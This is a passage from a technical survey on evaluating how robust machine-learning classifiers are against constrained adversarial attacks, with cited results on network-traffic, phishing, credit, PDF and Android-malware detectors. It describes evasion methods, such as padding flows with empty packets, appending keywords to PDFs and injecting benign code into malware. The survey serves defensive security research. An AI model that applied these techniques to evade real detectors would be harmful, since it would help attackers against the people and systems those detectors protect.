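| Range and type | $l_j\le x'_j\le u_j$, often with $x'_j$ a whole number | The number of packets is a whole number, at least 1 |
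| Budget | $d(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}')\le d_{\max}$ | At most three features change |
| Link between features | $g(\mathbf{x}')=0$ or $g(\mathbf{x}')\le0$ | Mean payload × packets = total payload |
| Preserved function | Some real object has the features $\mathbf{x}'$ and still works | The flow still delivers the attack |

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on classifiers that use tabular data. Of these, 38 enforced feature ranges and types, 33 kept some features fixed, 28 enforced links between features, and only 13 did all three.

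Whether a feature is fixed depends on the attacker. Dyrmishi and colleagues count a feature as fixed if changing it is impossible or too expensive, and a change that is too expensive for one attacker may not be for another. Someone who has broken into a mail relay, for example, can alter headers that an ordinary spammer can't.

Each feature's range and type need to be written down, even if they seem obvious, because attacks designed for images don't enforce them. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), one such attack produced values as high as 247,739 for a categorical feature called "State". Ranges also matter for poisoning. Biggio and colleagues limited each feature to a range when they searched for the most harmful training sample to add to a linear classifier. The damage kept growing as the sample moved further out, so the search ended in a corner of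 the permitted region, and the range they chose determined how harmful the attack could be.

A budget usually describes what the attacker is willing to spend, whereas the other constraints describe what is possible. The Hamming distance counts the features that differ between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$, and the Manhattan distance adds up the sizes of the changes. The Manhattan distance makes little sense when features have different units, since it treats one extra packet like one extra byte. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, a system for attacking tabular classifiers, divide each change by the feature's range $R_j$ and limit the largest result:

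$$\max_j \frac{|x'_j-x_j|}{R_j}\le\varepsilon$$

One version of their attack also keeps the number of changed features low, but changing few features does not guarantee that the sample keeps its meaning. In an example from Dyrmishi and colleagues, changing a loan applicant's status from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one feature. The bank would probably be right to refuse the altered application, so a classifier that rejects it has not made an error.

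Features can be linked by exact equations or looser rules. For instance, an applicant's total debt equals mortgage debt plus credit card debt. Ben-Tov and colleagues give an example from phishing detection, where the features include the percentage of hyperlinks on a page that are empty and the percentage that lead to other sites. An attack that changes these separately may produce a page with 100% empty hyperlinks and 20% external ones, which is impossible. An attack can avoid such results by grouping linked features into families and updating the whole family when one member changes. The attack framework FENCE does this, according to *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022).

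### A change that no real flow can produce

Suppose the flow detector calculates

$$\text{score}=0.01\times\text{mean payload in bytes}+0.2\times\text{number of packets}$$

and flags any flow that scores above 6. The attacker has to deliver 5,000 bytes and sends them in 10 packets. The mean payload is 500 bytes, so the score is $5+2=7$ and the detector flags the flow.

An evaluator who treats the features as independent can lower the mean packet size to 250 bytes and leave the other features unchanged. The score falls to 4.5, and the attack appears to succeed. But ten packets with a mean size of 250 bytes carry only 2,500 bytes, so no flow with these features can deliver the attacker's 5,000 bytes.

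A real attacker could lower the mean by adding empty packets. With $n$ packets in total, the mean is $5{,}000/n$ and the score is:

$$\frac{50}{n}+0.2\,n$$

| Packets | Mean payload | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 7.0 |
| 13 | 385 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 313 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 250 | 6.5 |
| 25 | 200 | 7.0 |

The score is lowest at 16 packets, where it is about 6.3, so the detector flags the flow no matter how many empty packets the attacker adds. A test that ignored the link between the features would have reported a weakness that this attacker can't exploit.

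The detector is safe only against this kind of change. If the attacker could compress the payload to 4,500 bytes, sending it in 15 packets would give a score of exactly 6, which the detector does not flag. Splitting the 5,000 bytes evenly between two connections, with 11 packets each, would lower each flow's score further, to about 4.5. The equation for the mean always holds, but the evaluator still has to find out whether the attacker can shrink or split the payload.

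### Feature space and problem space

The problem space contains the real objects that a classifier has to classify, such as flows, emails and files. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns each object $z$ into a vector of numbers, $\mathbf{x}=\varphi(z)$, which the classifier takes as input. These vectors belong to the feature space.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains that in fields such as software, there is usually no way to reverse the mapping from objects to feature vectors. Many objects can share one vector, such as two emails that contain the same words in a different order, and some vectors correspond to no object.

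Attacks in feature space are convenient because the evaluator can often calculate which change to the feature values lowers the score fastest. The evaluator must then find a real object with those values. This is easy if the attacker can change each feature separately, as with a filter that records which words occur. It is harder if the filter counts three-character sequences. Replacing "cheap" with "che4p" removes "hea" and "eap" and creates "he4" and "e4p", and the spammer can't make one of these changes without the others. For such features, Biggio and colleagues suggest editing the real object at every step of the attack, choosing the edit that brings its features closest to the desired vector.

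### Adding content to a PDF file

The same researchers tested a one-way constraint on a detector of malicious PDF files. A PDF file consists of objects whose types are given by keywords, and the detector's features were the counts of about 100 keywords. Removing an object can corrupt the file. Inserting one is easy, because the format allows anyone to append a new version of the document. The researchers therefore let the attacker increase keyword counts but not reduce them:

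$$x_j\le x'_j\le100\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad \sum_j (x'_j-x_j)\le d_{\max}$$

Each detector was trained on 500 files and tested on another 500, with its threshold set to flag 0.5% of the legitimate files. One detector was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with as wide a gap as possible. An attacker who knew its weights could almost always evade it by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The attacker starts with the most useful feature, as with a spam filter whose word weights are known, but here can add the same keyword repeatedly until its count reaches the cap of 100.

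The ban on removing content therefore gave this detector little protection. The same ban would fully protect a monotonic classifier, whose malicious score can only rise as the attacker adds features. Pierazzi and colleagues report that such classifiers exist for Windows malware but raise many false alarms and detect 13% less malware on average. The researchers also leave open whether an attacker could start from a benign program, which has a low score, and add only a small malicious part.

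The PDF attack changed keyword counts. Biggio and colleagues described how an attacker could increase them, for example by inserting comments or pages. Adding a page would probably add other keywords too, but the attack's constraints do not include this link.

### Constraints on the real object

Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. If the attacker wants to change the features by $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the altered object $z'$ will in general have the features

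$$\varphi(z')=\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}+\boldsymbol{\eta},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ contains the side effects. In the traffic example, adding ten empty packets halves the mean payload, as the attacker intended, and this lowers the score by 2.5. The side effect is ten more packets, which raises the score by 2. There the evaluator can calculate the side effects in advance, but with software this is usually impossible.

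The evaluator has to state four things to specify what the attacker can do to a real object. The table shows how Pierazzi and colleagues stated them for an attack on DREBIN, a linear classifier that detects Android malware. DREBIN's features record whether an app contains particular components, such as permissions and web addresses.

| Constraint | What the evaluator states | Android attack |
|---|---|---|
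| Available transformations | Which edits the attacker can make automatically | Copy working pieces of code from benign apps into the malicious app, and remove nothing |
| Preserved semantics | Which tests the original and altered objects must pass with the same result | The added code never runs, so the app behaves as before |
| Plausibility | What the object must look like to a person who inspects it | The added code comes from real apps, and the altered app installs and starts |
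| Robustness to preprocessing | Which automatic clean-up the changes must survive | Tools that delete unused code can't easily tell that the added code never runs |

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so evaluators must rely on tests to check that a modified program preserves the original's semantics. Preprocessing is also easy to forget. For instance, a spammer who hides harmless words in white text on a white background gains nothing if the filter removes invisible text before it analyzes the message.

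Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that if no permitted change to the feature vector fools the classifier, no real attack can either, but only if the feature constraints permit everything that a real attack could produce. The reverse isn't true, as the edited mean in the traffic example shows. But a successful feature-space attack does guarantee a real one if the attacker knows how to produce every permitted change with real edits. Attackers of image classifiers nearly meet this condition because they can set each pixel separately.

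### The Android experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly 10% of them malware. They carried out the attack as follows:

1. Find the 500 features that count most strongly towards the benign class, and extract five pieces of code for each from benign apps.
2. Insert each piece into a minimal app to measure all the features it brings with it, and discard any piece whose overall effect is to make an app look malicious.
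3. For each malicious app, select the most useful pieces until the classifier should accept the app as benign. Skip any piece that adds more than one permission, or a permission that Android lists as dangerous.
4. Insert the selected pieces and check that the classifier accepts the finished app.

The attack targeted the ordinary DREBIN classifier and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Every app that the software managed to alter evaded detection. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds.

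The 100% success rate leaves out the apps on which the software failed. The software worked on 89.5% of apps in the easiest setting, where the attacker only had to get past DREBIN's threshold. In the hardest setting, where the attacker had to get well past the threshold of Sec-SVM, it worked on 73.3%. The researchers attribute the failures to bugs in their code-analysis tool, so an attacker with a better tool might succeed more often. They also assumed that the attacker knew everything about the classifier, and they checked only that the altered apps installed and ran, without testing every function.

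Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features. But one piece of code can add many features, and the apps that evaded Sec-SVM were similar to those that evaded DREBIN in measures such as size. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates the security of Sec-SVM. An evaluator who sets a Hamming budget for malware should therefore check how many features a single edit can change.

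### Where constraints come from

The most reliable constraints come from feature definitions and from protocol and file specifications. The program that computes the features determines their types, many of their ranges, and equations such as the one for the mean payload. Specifications add other constraints. For example, only flows that use TCP, one of the internet's main protocols, can have TCP flags, which are control signals in the packets. Experts can add rules about what an attack needs to work, such as which parts of a malicious file must remain.

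Rules that link features can also come from data. In the studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 14 took these rules from expert knowledge and 5 extracted them automatically. Another 13 relied mostly on models that generate realistic samples, in the hope that the samples would satisfy the rules. This is risky, because one study they cite found that up to 99% of such samples broke the rules.

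The evaluator then has to make the simulated attack obey the rules. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, include the constraints in the quantity that the attack tries to optimise. Djilani and colleagues likewise turn each rule into a penalty for breaking it. For the flow detector, the penalty could be

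$$|\text{mean payload}\times\text{packets}-\text{total payload}|,$$

which is 0 for any real flow and 2,500 for the one with the edited mean. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) lets the evaluator give stricter rules a larger weight. Since a penalty only discourages violations, the evaluator still has to check the finished samples.

CaFA instead changes the features first and then uses a logic solver to find nearby values that satisfy all the rules. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses the same method. It takes the features' types and ranges from their design, but mines the links between features from data because they are hard to specify.

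### Mining rules from data

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, mined rules with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each rule that any sample breaks. Suppose the only features are whether a flow uses TCP and whether it has TCP flags. There are four possible rules that combine the two:

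| Possible rule | What would delete it |
|---|---|
| Every flow without TCP has flags | A flow with neither TCP nor flags |
| No TCP flow has flags | A TCP flow with flags |
| Only TCP flows have flags | A flow with flags but without TCP |
| Every TCP flow has flags | A TCP flow without flags |

If every TCP flow in the data has flags and no other flow does, the algorithm deletes the first two rules and keeps the last two. One of the rules it keeps, that only TCP flows have flags, is a real limit. The other, that every TCP flow has flags, holds only in this data, because attackers sometimes scan networks with TCP packets in which no flag is set. An evaluator who adopted that rule would wrongly exclude these scans. A single corrupted record of a non-TCP flow with flags would also cause the algorithm to delete the rule that is a real limit.

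Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm finds the correct rules only if the data represent the field well and contain no errors. They also prove that mined rules strict enough to exclude every impossible sample amount to memorising the training data.

Ben-Tov and colleagues reduce the problem of corrupted records by keeping rules that up to 1% of the training data violate, but rare behaviour that is possible may then look impossible. They tested several sets of rules on records from a bank's marketing campaign. They measured how many of 1,500 genuine records held out from mining satisfied all the rules. They also altered records to break one of four handwritten rules, and measured how often the mined rules caught the change.

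| Mined rules | Genuine records accepted | Altered records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 51,000, with Valiant's algorithm | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| 100, with exceptions allowed | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000, with exceptions allowed | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million, with exceptions allowed | 14.4% | 100% |

The rule sets that accepted almost all genuine records caught few of the altered ones. The largest set caught all the altered records, but would also have classed 86% of genuine records as impossible. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the 5,000-rule set in their main experiments, although it rejected nearly 12% of genuine records, any of which an attacker could imitate.

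Mined rules can also miss important links between features. The same researchers' rules included obvious limits, such as that a web address can't contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler relationships between the percentages of different kinds of hyperlink. The researchers took 11 real phishing pages and tried to edit each by hand to match the feature vector their attack had produced. Up to about 55% of the pages evaded the detector. Adding the mined rules did not make the vectors any easier to turn into real pages than changing as few features as possible did.

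### Telling a correlation from a hard limit

Even rules that people write can be mere correlations. One of the four handwritten rules for the bank data requires every student to be single and at most 35 years old, but only 99.8% of the records satisfied it. Another requires everyone with an administrative job to have secondary education as their level of schooling. The researchers report that 100.0% of records satisfied this rule, but nothing prevents an administrator from having a degree. But a customer whom the bank did not contact in an earlier campaign can't have a known result from that campaign. This rule follows from what the two features mean, so it would hold in any correct data.

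Mistaking a correlation between features for a hard limit is usually worse than missing a real constraint. If a real constraint is missing, the test may include impossible attacks and make the classifier look weaker than it is, but the evaluator can discover this by trying to build the objects those attacks require. A false constraint excludes attacks that could happen, and the evaluator can't tell from the results that they were left out.

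Sheatsley and colleagues argue that samples which break the constraints pose no risk, because a vigilant system could discard them. This is true only if the deployed system checks the constraints. A bank could enforce "students are at most 35" by rejecting all older students, but it would lose genuine customers. If the bank doesn't check, an application from an invented 50-year-old student may look unusual, but the attacker can still submit it.

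For each doubtful rule, the evaluator should therefore ask what would stop an attacker from breaking it. The answer might be arithmetic, a file format, a check in the deployed system, or the need to keep the attack working. If none of these applies, the evaluator can try to build an object that breaks the rule. To test whether every TCP flow must have flags, for example, the evaluator need only send a TCP packet without any and see whether the detector records it.

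## How much do feature constraints change the measured result?

Ignoring feature constraints can make a classifier look either less secure or more secure than it is. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a study of attacks on industrial intrusion detectors, gives the usual view that success rates in feature space systematically overestimate what an attacker can achieve with real objects. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, a benchmark for classifiers of tabular data, conclude instead that ignoring constraints leads to overestimating robustness.

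How much feature constraints change the measured result depends on how the evaluator counts impossible samples. Suppose an attack that ignores the constraints alters 100 malicious flows, and the detector misses 90 of them, but only 10 of those 90 could exist as real traffic. An evaluator who counts every miss reports a success rate of 90%, while one who counts only the possible flows reports 10%. If a better attack that obeys the constraints throughout can get 60 of the flows past the detector, then 90% was too high and 10% was far too low.

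### Network traffic

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) makes the most direct recent comparison. Zaro trained two tree-based detectors (a random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of benign flows. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, but not those that describe the server's replies or the TCP flags.

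Zaro ran the attacks in two versions. Both kept features within their ranges, rounded whole numbers, and kept each minimum below its mean and each mean below its maximum. Only one version also enforced eight equations, such as bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration. It did this by recalculating the derived features after every step of the attack. All the genuine test flows satisfied these equations. When the attack ignored them, the share of altered flows that broke an equation, averaged over the eight equations, was between 74% and 93%.

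The table shows the share of altered attack flows that each detector still caught. A "moderate" change at most roughly doubles a typical feature, while a "large" change can multiply it by about five. The moderate columns show results for the most successful of several attacks. The large columns show results for a single attack that changes one feature at a time and monitors the detector's score.

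| Detector | Moderate, equations ignored | Moderate, equations enforced | Large, equations ignored | Large, equations enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| XGBoost | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9% | 94.3% | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 93.2% | 66.7% | 65.6% |

Most of the altered flows had been impossible, yet enforcing the equations hardly changed the results, probably because the attacker still controlled the quantities used to compute the derived features. For example, an attacker can lower the byte rate by making the connection last longer. One equation was enough to defeat the attack on the invented flow detector in the previous section, but that detector used only two features, and changing one in the attacker's favor made the other worse for the attacker.

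Both versions of the experiment kept the same features fixed, so it isolates the effect of the equations. Zaro suspects that the tree-based detectors resisted the attack because they rely on features the attacker could not change, but did not test this. Nassiri and colleagues treated every feature as changeable and evaded XGBoost much more often on N-BaIoT, though their data and attack also differed.

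Satisfying eight equations also doesn't guarantee that a matching series of packets exists. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that one type of attack's changes lost their effect once the traffic was saved as a packet file and read back in. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack by Tan and colleagues that does work on real packets. It modifies outgoing packets as they are sent, and its evasion rate was at least 64.2% on most of the classifiers they tested.

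### Phishing, credit and botnet data

The differences in TabularBench are much larger, partly because of how it scores attacks. It reports robust accuracy, the share of samples from the class under attack that the classifier still classifies correctly. If an attack produces an impossible sample, the benchmark counts the attack as failed and replaces the sample with the original.

One of the benchmark's data sets contains 11,430 web addresses, half of them phishing. Each address has 63 features, which must obey 14 rules. One rule is that a hostname can't be longer than the address that contains it. Five neural network designs were tested against two attacks, one that ignored the rules and one that obeyed them.

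| Classifier | Accuracy on phishing, no attack | Attack ignores rules | Attack obeys rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| VIME | 92.5% | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 29.9% | 11.0% |

An evaluator who used only the attack that ignores feature constraints would choose RLN, but an attacker who obeys the constraints can evade RLN almost every time. STG is the best choice against the attacker who obeys them, yet it would come third in that evaluation. RLN and TabTransformer did well in the middle column because most of the attack's outputs were invalid or failed to fool them, and the score does not distinguish these two cases.

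On a credit-scoring data set, an attack that ignored the feature constraints did not lower the accuracy of any of the five classifiers. An attack that obeyed them reduced RLN's accuracy from 68.3% to 0% and TabNet's from 67.4% to 0.4%. On botnet traffic with 360 constraints, TabNet's accuracy stayed at 96.1% under the attack that ignored them and fell to 0% under the attack that obeyed them.

A sample can break a rule by a tiny amount, so it is not always clear whether to count it or discard it as impossible. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) therefore adds up the squared violations of six rules on the same kind of credit data. Its attack fooled the classifier about as often as earlier constrained attacks, but its samples came much closer to satisfying the rules. An evaluator who discards invalid samples should state how large a violation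 they tolerate, because an attack discarded over a rounding error may otherwise count as a successful defence.

### Is the classifier safe, or is the attack weak?

When a constrained attack fails, either no feasible sample evades the classifier or the attack missed one that does. Early studies disagreed about whether constraints protect a classifier. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) reported that its own attacks on intrusion detection data caused misclassification rates above 95%, comparable to those in unconstrained domains. It had predicted that existing attack algorithms would do worse in constrained domains, but it concluded that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust. A year later, Sheatsley and colleagues enforced rules mined with Valiant's algorithm, obtained low attack success rates, and argued that such constraints do make classifiers more robust.

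Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the phishing part of that experiment with a stronger attack. They counted an attempt as successful only if the altered sample fooled the classifier and satisfied all the mined rules.

| Attack on the phishing classifier | Without access to the rules | With access to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sheatsley and colleagues' best, as they reported it | not reported | 60.0% |
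| Standard gradient attack, tuned | 3.3% | 67.1% |
| CaFA | 77.7% | 87.6% |

The standard gradient attack here is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts the features in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and pulls the result back inside the budget. Without the feature constraints, nearly all of PGD's samples were invalid. CaFA scales each step to the feature's range. When it repairs a sample, it changes as few features as possible, so the repair is less likely to undo the evasion.

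The earlier shortfall was therefore at least partly due to a weak attack. Exactly how much is uncertain, because Ben-Tov and colleagues had no access to the original code and their version of the earlier gradient attack reached only 32.4%. Also, few of the deliberately invalid bank records violated Valiant's rules, so obeying those rules may not restrict an attacker much.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, compared several constrained attacks on the same classifiers. They started from CPGD, a gradient attack from 2021 that adds a penalty for broken rules, and changed it in four ways to make CAPGD:

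- The attack halves its step size when progress stalls, instead of following a fixed schedule.
- After each step, it recalculates any feature that an equation determines.
- It starts once from the original sample and once from a random point nearby.
- Each step carries over part of the previous one, which helps the search keep moving in a useful direction.

They also tested MOEVA, a genetic algorithm. It combines and mutates a population of altered samples and keeps those that do best at fooling the classifier, staying close to the original and obeying the rules. It needs no gradients, but takes longer. Their combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first, then MOEVA on the samples where CAPGD failed. CAA is the attack that obeyed the rules in the benchmark results above, and Djilani and colleagues later used it against tabular foundation models.

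The table gives robust accuracy under attacks that all have to satisfy the same rules within the same budget.

| Data and classifier | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
| Credit, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
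| Botnet, STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

An evaluator who used only CPGD would have concluded that the rules protected all five of these classifiers. CAPGD easily evades the phishing and credit classifiers, but the botnet classifiers still look safe. MOEVA evades one of them, TabNet, which shows that the gradient attacks had failed on it because they searched poorly among the 360 rules.

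Raising MOEVA's search budget from the 100 generations used in these tests to 200 reduced the robust accuracy of both VIME and RLN on the botnet data to below 40%, and raising it to 1,000 reduced it to zero. The robust accuracy of TabTransformer and STG did not change even at 1,000 generations, which is fairly good evidence that they are safe within this budget, though a different kind of search might still succeed. Attacks also continue to improve. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, which looks for one alteration that works on many samples, reports success rates 2.9% to 47.9% above the strongest earlier method, on data that include loans and network traffic.

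Only an exact search can answer the question, and for decision trees this is sometimes feasible. Zaro wrote the evasion problem for the random forest and XGBoost as a mixed-integer program, in which a solver either finds an evading flow or proves that none exists. For moderate changes, the solver proved that at least 99.8% of the tested flows could not evade the random forest and that practically none could evade XGBoost. For large changes, the proven shares were 98.8% for the random forest and 99.3% for XGBoost. The proofs did not use the eight equations, but adding equations can only reduce the attacker's options, so the proofs also cover attackers who obey the equations and stay within the same limits. The neural networks have no such proof, so a better attack could still lower their scores.

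### Does training on impossible samples help?

Simulated attacks also supply the samples for adversarial training, but realistic samples are slow to generate. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues needed about 45 seconds to make one working variant of a malicious Windows program, but only 0.002 seconds to alter a feature vector with PGD. They tested in three domains whether training on the faster, unrealistic samples protects against realistic attacks.

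For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words, and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaced them with synonyms. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic attack was PGD, and the realistic one was *FENCE* (2019), an early attack by Chernikova and Oprea that keeps linked features consistent. For malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which edits program files and runs them to check that they still work. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on samples altered by the realistic attack.

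| Data | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic samples | Trained on realistic samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News articles | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

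Training on unrealistic samples protected the botnet detectors completely, although none of the samples satisfied the constraints. It helped a little with text and made almost no difference for malware, and using four times as many samples improved neither result. Malware samples from MOEVA satisfied every constraint the researchers had written down, but the detector trained on them scored 75.8%, slightly worse than with no hardening.

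Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing how the attacks change samples. They measured the cosine similarity between the two kinds of change, which is 1 when both point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnet traffic, about 0.9 for the two text data sets they examined, and 0.39 for malware. In the botnet data, PGD and FENCE also both changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 more than any other feature. In the malware data, AIMED changed features that MOEVA left alone and moved the samples much further.

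This explanation is plausible, but three domains are too few to test it well. Direction alone can't explain why the results for text and botnet traffic differed, since their similarities were almost the same. The researchers say the result for text was weaker because synonyms cover a wider range of samples than misspellings do. Some individual results are also less impressive than they look. The Rbot detector was poor even without an attack, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.64. The detector trained on AIMED samples was tested only against AIMED, so its 95.2% may not hold for other ways of editing a program.

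Which attacks count as unrealistic also depends on the application. The researchers classed misspellings as unrealistic because a spelling checker catches most of them, but misspelling is one of the most realistic attacks on a spam filter.

Later results fit this pattern, though they don't repeat the experiment. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, training on PGD samples raised VIME's robust accuracy on botnet traffic from 40.8% to 94.0%, even though the test used CAA, a stronger attack than FENCE. On phishing, it raised RLN's from 10.8% to 56.2%. Results for other classifiers were mixed. TabNet's 91.8% on phishing was one of the best scores, but it is misleading because robust accuracy covers only the class under attack. A classifier can score well by labeling almost everything malicious, and the detailed results in TabularBench imply that TabNet flagged about 59% of legitimate addresses.

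*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested defences for detectors that adapt to new data each month. It concludes that adversarial training designed for attacks on images does not carry over to malware. Training on attack samples was essential for defending against PGD, but brought only marginal gains against MalGuise, which alters the program itself, and made ordinary detection much worse. The undefended detector already resisted MalGuise surprisingly well, which left less room for improvement.

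### When an evaluator can ignore constraints

Removing constraints can only give the attacker more options. A test without them therefore safely overestimates the danger if the evaluator counts every evasion, including the impossible ones, and the search is close to exhaustive. TabularBench discards impossible samples, so its results for attacks that ignore the constraints are not safe overestimates. CPGD's results on the phishing data are not safe overestimates either, because the search was too weak.

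The test also has to allow everything the real attacker can do, and a small perturbation budget can rule out some real attacks even when the test obeys every feature constraint. In TabularBench, five malware classifiers kept a robust accuracy of 93% to 97% against CAA, and the benchmark describes them as completely robust. AIMED attacked a random forest that used the same 24,222 features, and about 24% of the malware the classifier had previously detected then evaded it. The classifiers differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. But AIMED makes much larger changes in feature space than attacks like CAA are allowed to make, because editing a file can alter hundreds of features at once.

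Even a safe overestimate can mislead an evaluator who is choosing between classifiers. Suppose detector A misses 40% of altered samples when the test ignores constraints and 5% when it enforces them, while B misses 20% and 18%. The unconstrained figures are valid upper bounds, but they make B look more secure, even though a real attacker would succeed more often against B. The two neural networks in Zaro's experiment switched ranks in this way when the attack made moderate changes to the samples. FT-Transformer was 3.7 points ahead when the attack ignored the equations and 1.1 points behind when it obeyed them, though differences this small could be due to chance.

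An evaluator can skip the constraints if the overestimated evasion rate is already low enough to accept, as with Zaro's two tree-based detectors. If it is high, or if the evaluator has to rank several classifiers, it is worth building a constrained attack and increasing its search budget until the results stop changing. If classifiers tie, the evaluator needs other tests to choose between them. Zaro's random forest and XGBoost were equally hard to evade with altered versions of known attacks, but when Zaro left one family of attacks out of training, the random forest detected 76% of that family's flows on average and XGBoost only 40%.

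## How does a specification become training and test sets?

To measure security with the altered samples from a simulated attack, the evaluator has to mix them with unaltered data in the proportions given in the capability specification. Biggio and colleagues published a short sampling procedure for this in 2014. It draws in turn from each of the three factors of their joint distribution of label, attack marker and features.

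The evaluator first divides the collected data into training and test data. If the attacker can change only one of these, the other stays as it is. For the data the attacker can change, the evaluator needs the class prior $p(Y)$ and the attacker's share of each class, $p(A{=}\mathrm{T}|Y)$. The evaluator also needs a pool of samples for each combination of class $Y$ and attack marker $A$, to approximate the feature distribution $p(\mathbf{X}|Y,A)$. The untouched pools come directly from the collected data, and the attack pools come from a simulation, such as a program that misspells words in spam.

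### Drawing one sample at a time

The procedure repeats three steps until the data set is large enough:

1. Draw a class $y$ from $p(Y)$.
2. Draw a marker $a$, T or F, from $p(A|Y{=}y)$.
3. Draw a feature vector from the pool for that class and marker, leaving the original in the pool, and add it to the data set with the label $y$.

If the evaluator has a formula for $p(\mathbf{X}|Y,A)$, step 3 uses the formula instead of a pool.

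Suppose that 40% of test emails are spam, that spammers disguise half of the spam, and that nobody alters legitimate mail. For each test email, the evaluator draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.4, the email is spam, and the evaluator draws again. If the second number is below 0.5, the email is an attack sample.

| Draw | First number | Class | Second number | Marker | Email comes from |
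|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | L | not needed | F | Legitimate mail |
| 2 | 0.15 | M | 0.31 | T | Disguised spam |
| 3 | 0.38 | M | 0.84 | F | Ordinary spam |
| 4 | 0.91 | L | not needed | F | Legitimate mail |
| 5 | 0.55 | L | not needed | F | Legitimate mail |
| 6 | 0.07 | M | 0.46 | T | Disguised spam |

A thousand draws would give about 600 legitimate emails, 200 ordinary spam emails and 200 disguised ones. The number of disguised emails will vary between runs, with a standard deviation of about 13. This variation is a problem when the specification gives a count. An evaluator who used the procedure to simulate the 101 dictionary emails among 10,101 would usually get between 81 and 121 of them. It is better to insert exactly 101 and randomize only their contents.

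The published procedure keeps each sample's label but discards its marker. Recording the marker takes no extra work and lets the evaluator calculate separate detection rates for attack samples and untouched ones.

Because the originals stay in the pool, some samples appear more than once. If the evaluator draws 10,000 emails from a pool of 10,000, about 37% of the pool never appears. Repeated samples only add some noise to the result in a test set, but in a training set they can change the attack, since a hundred copies of one poisoned email may affect the classifier differently from a hundred distinct emails. The simulation also limits the number of distinct attack samples. A program that disguises each of 4,000 spam emails in one fixed way can produce at most 4,000.

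### When attack samples depend on one another

The three steps assume that the evaluator can create each attack sample without looking at the others. This is reasonable for a spammer who disguises messages one by one, but not for a poisoner who designs each sample to suit the current training set, including the poisoned samples already in it. Biggio and colleagues describe such an attack in their chapter on support vector machines. Two samples that would each do a lot of damage alone may do little more damage together than one would alone if they have the same effect on the classifier.

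For such attacks, the evaluator changes the order of the work:

1. Draw the labels and markers for the whole data set.
2. Fill in the features of all the untouched samples.
3. Create the attack samples one at a time, each in response to the data set so far.

An attack that has to retrain the classifier before each new sample needs about 200 rounds of training to produce 200 poisoned samples. Choosing the most harmful sample at each step also doesn't guarantee the most harmful set, so the test may understate the worst case. The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues avoids this underestimate by choosing all the samples together, but it is practical only for small linear models.

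### Why the split should follow the calendar

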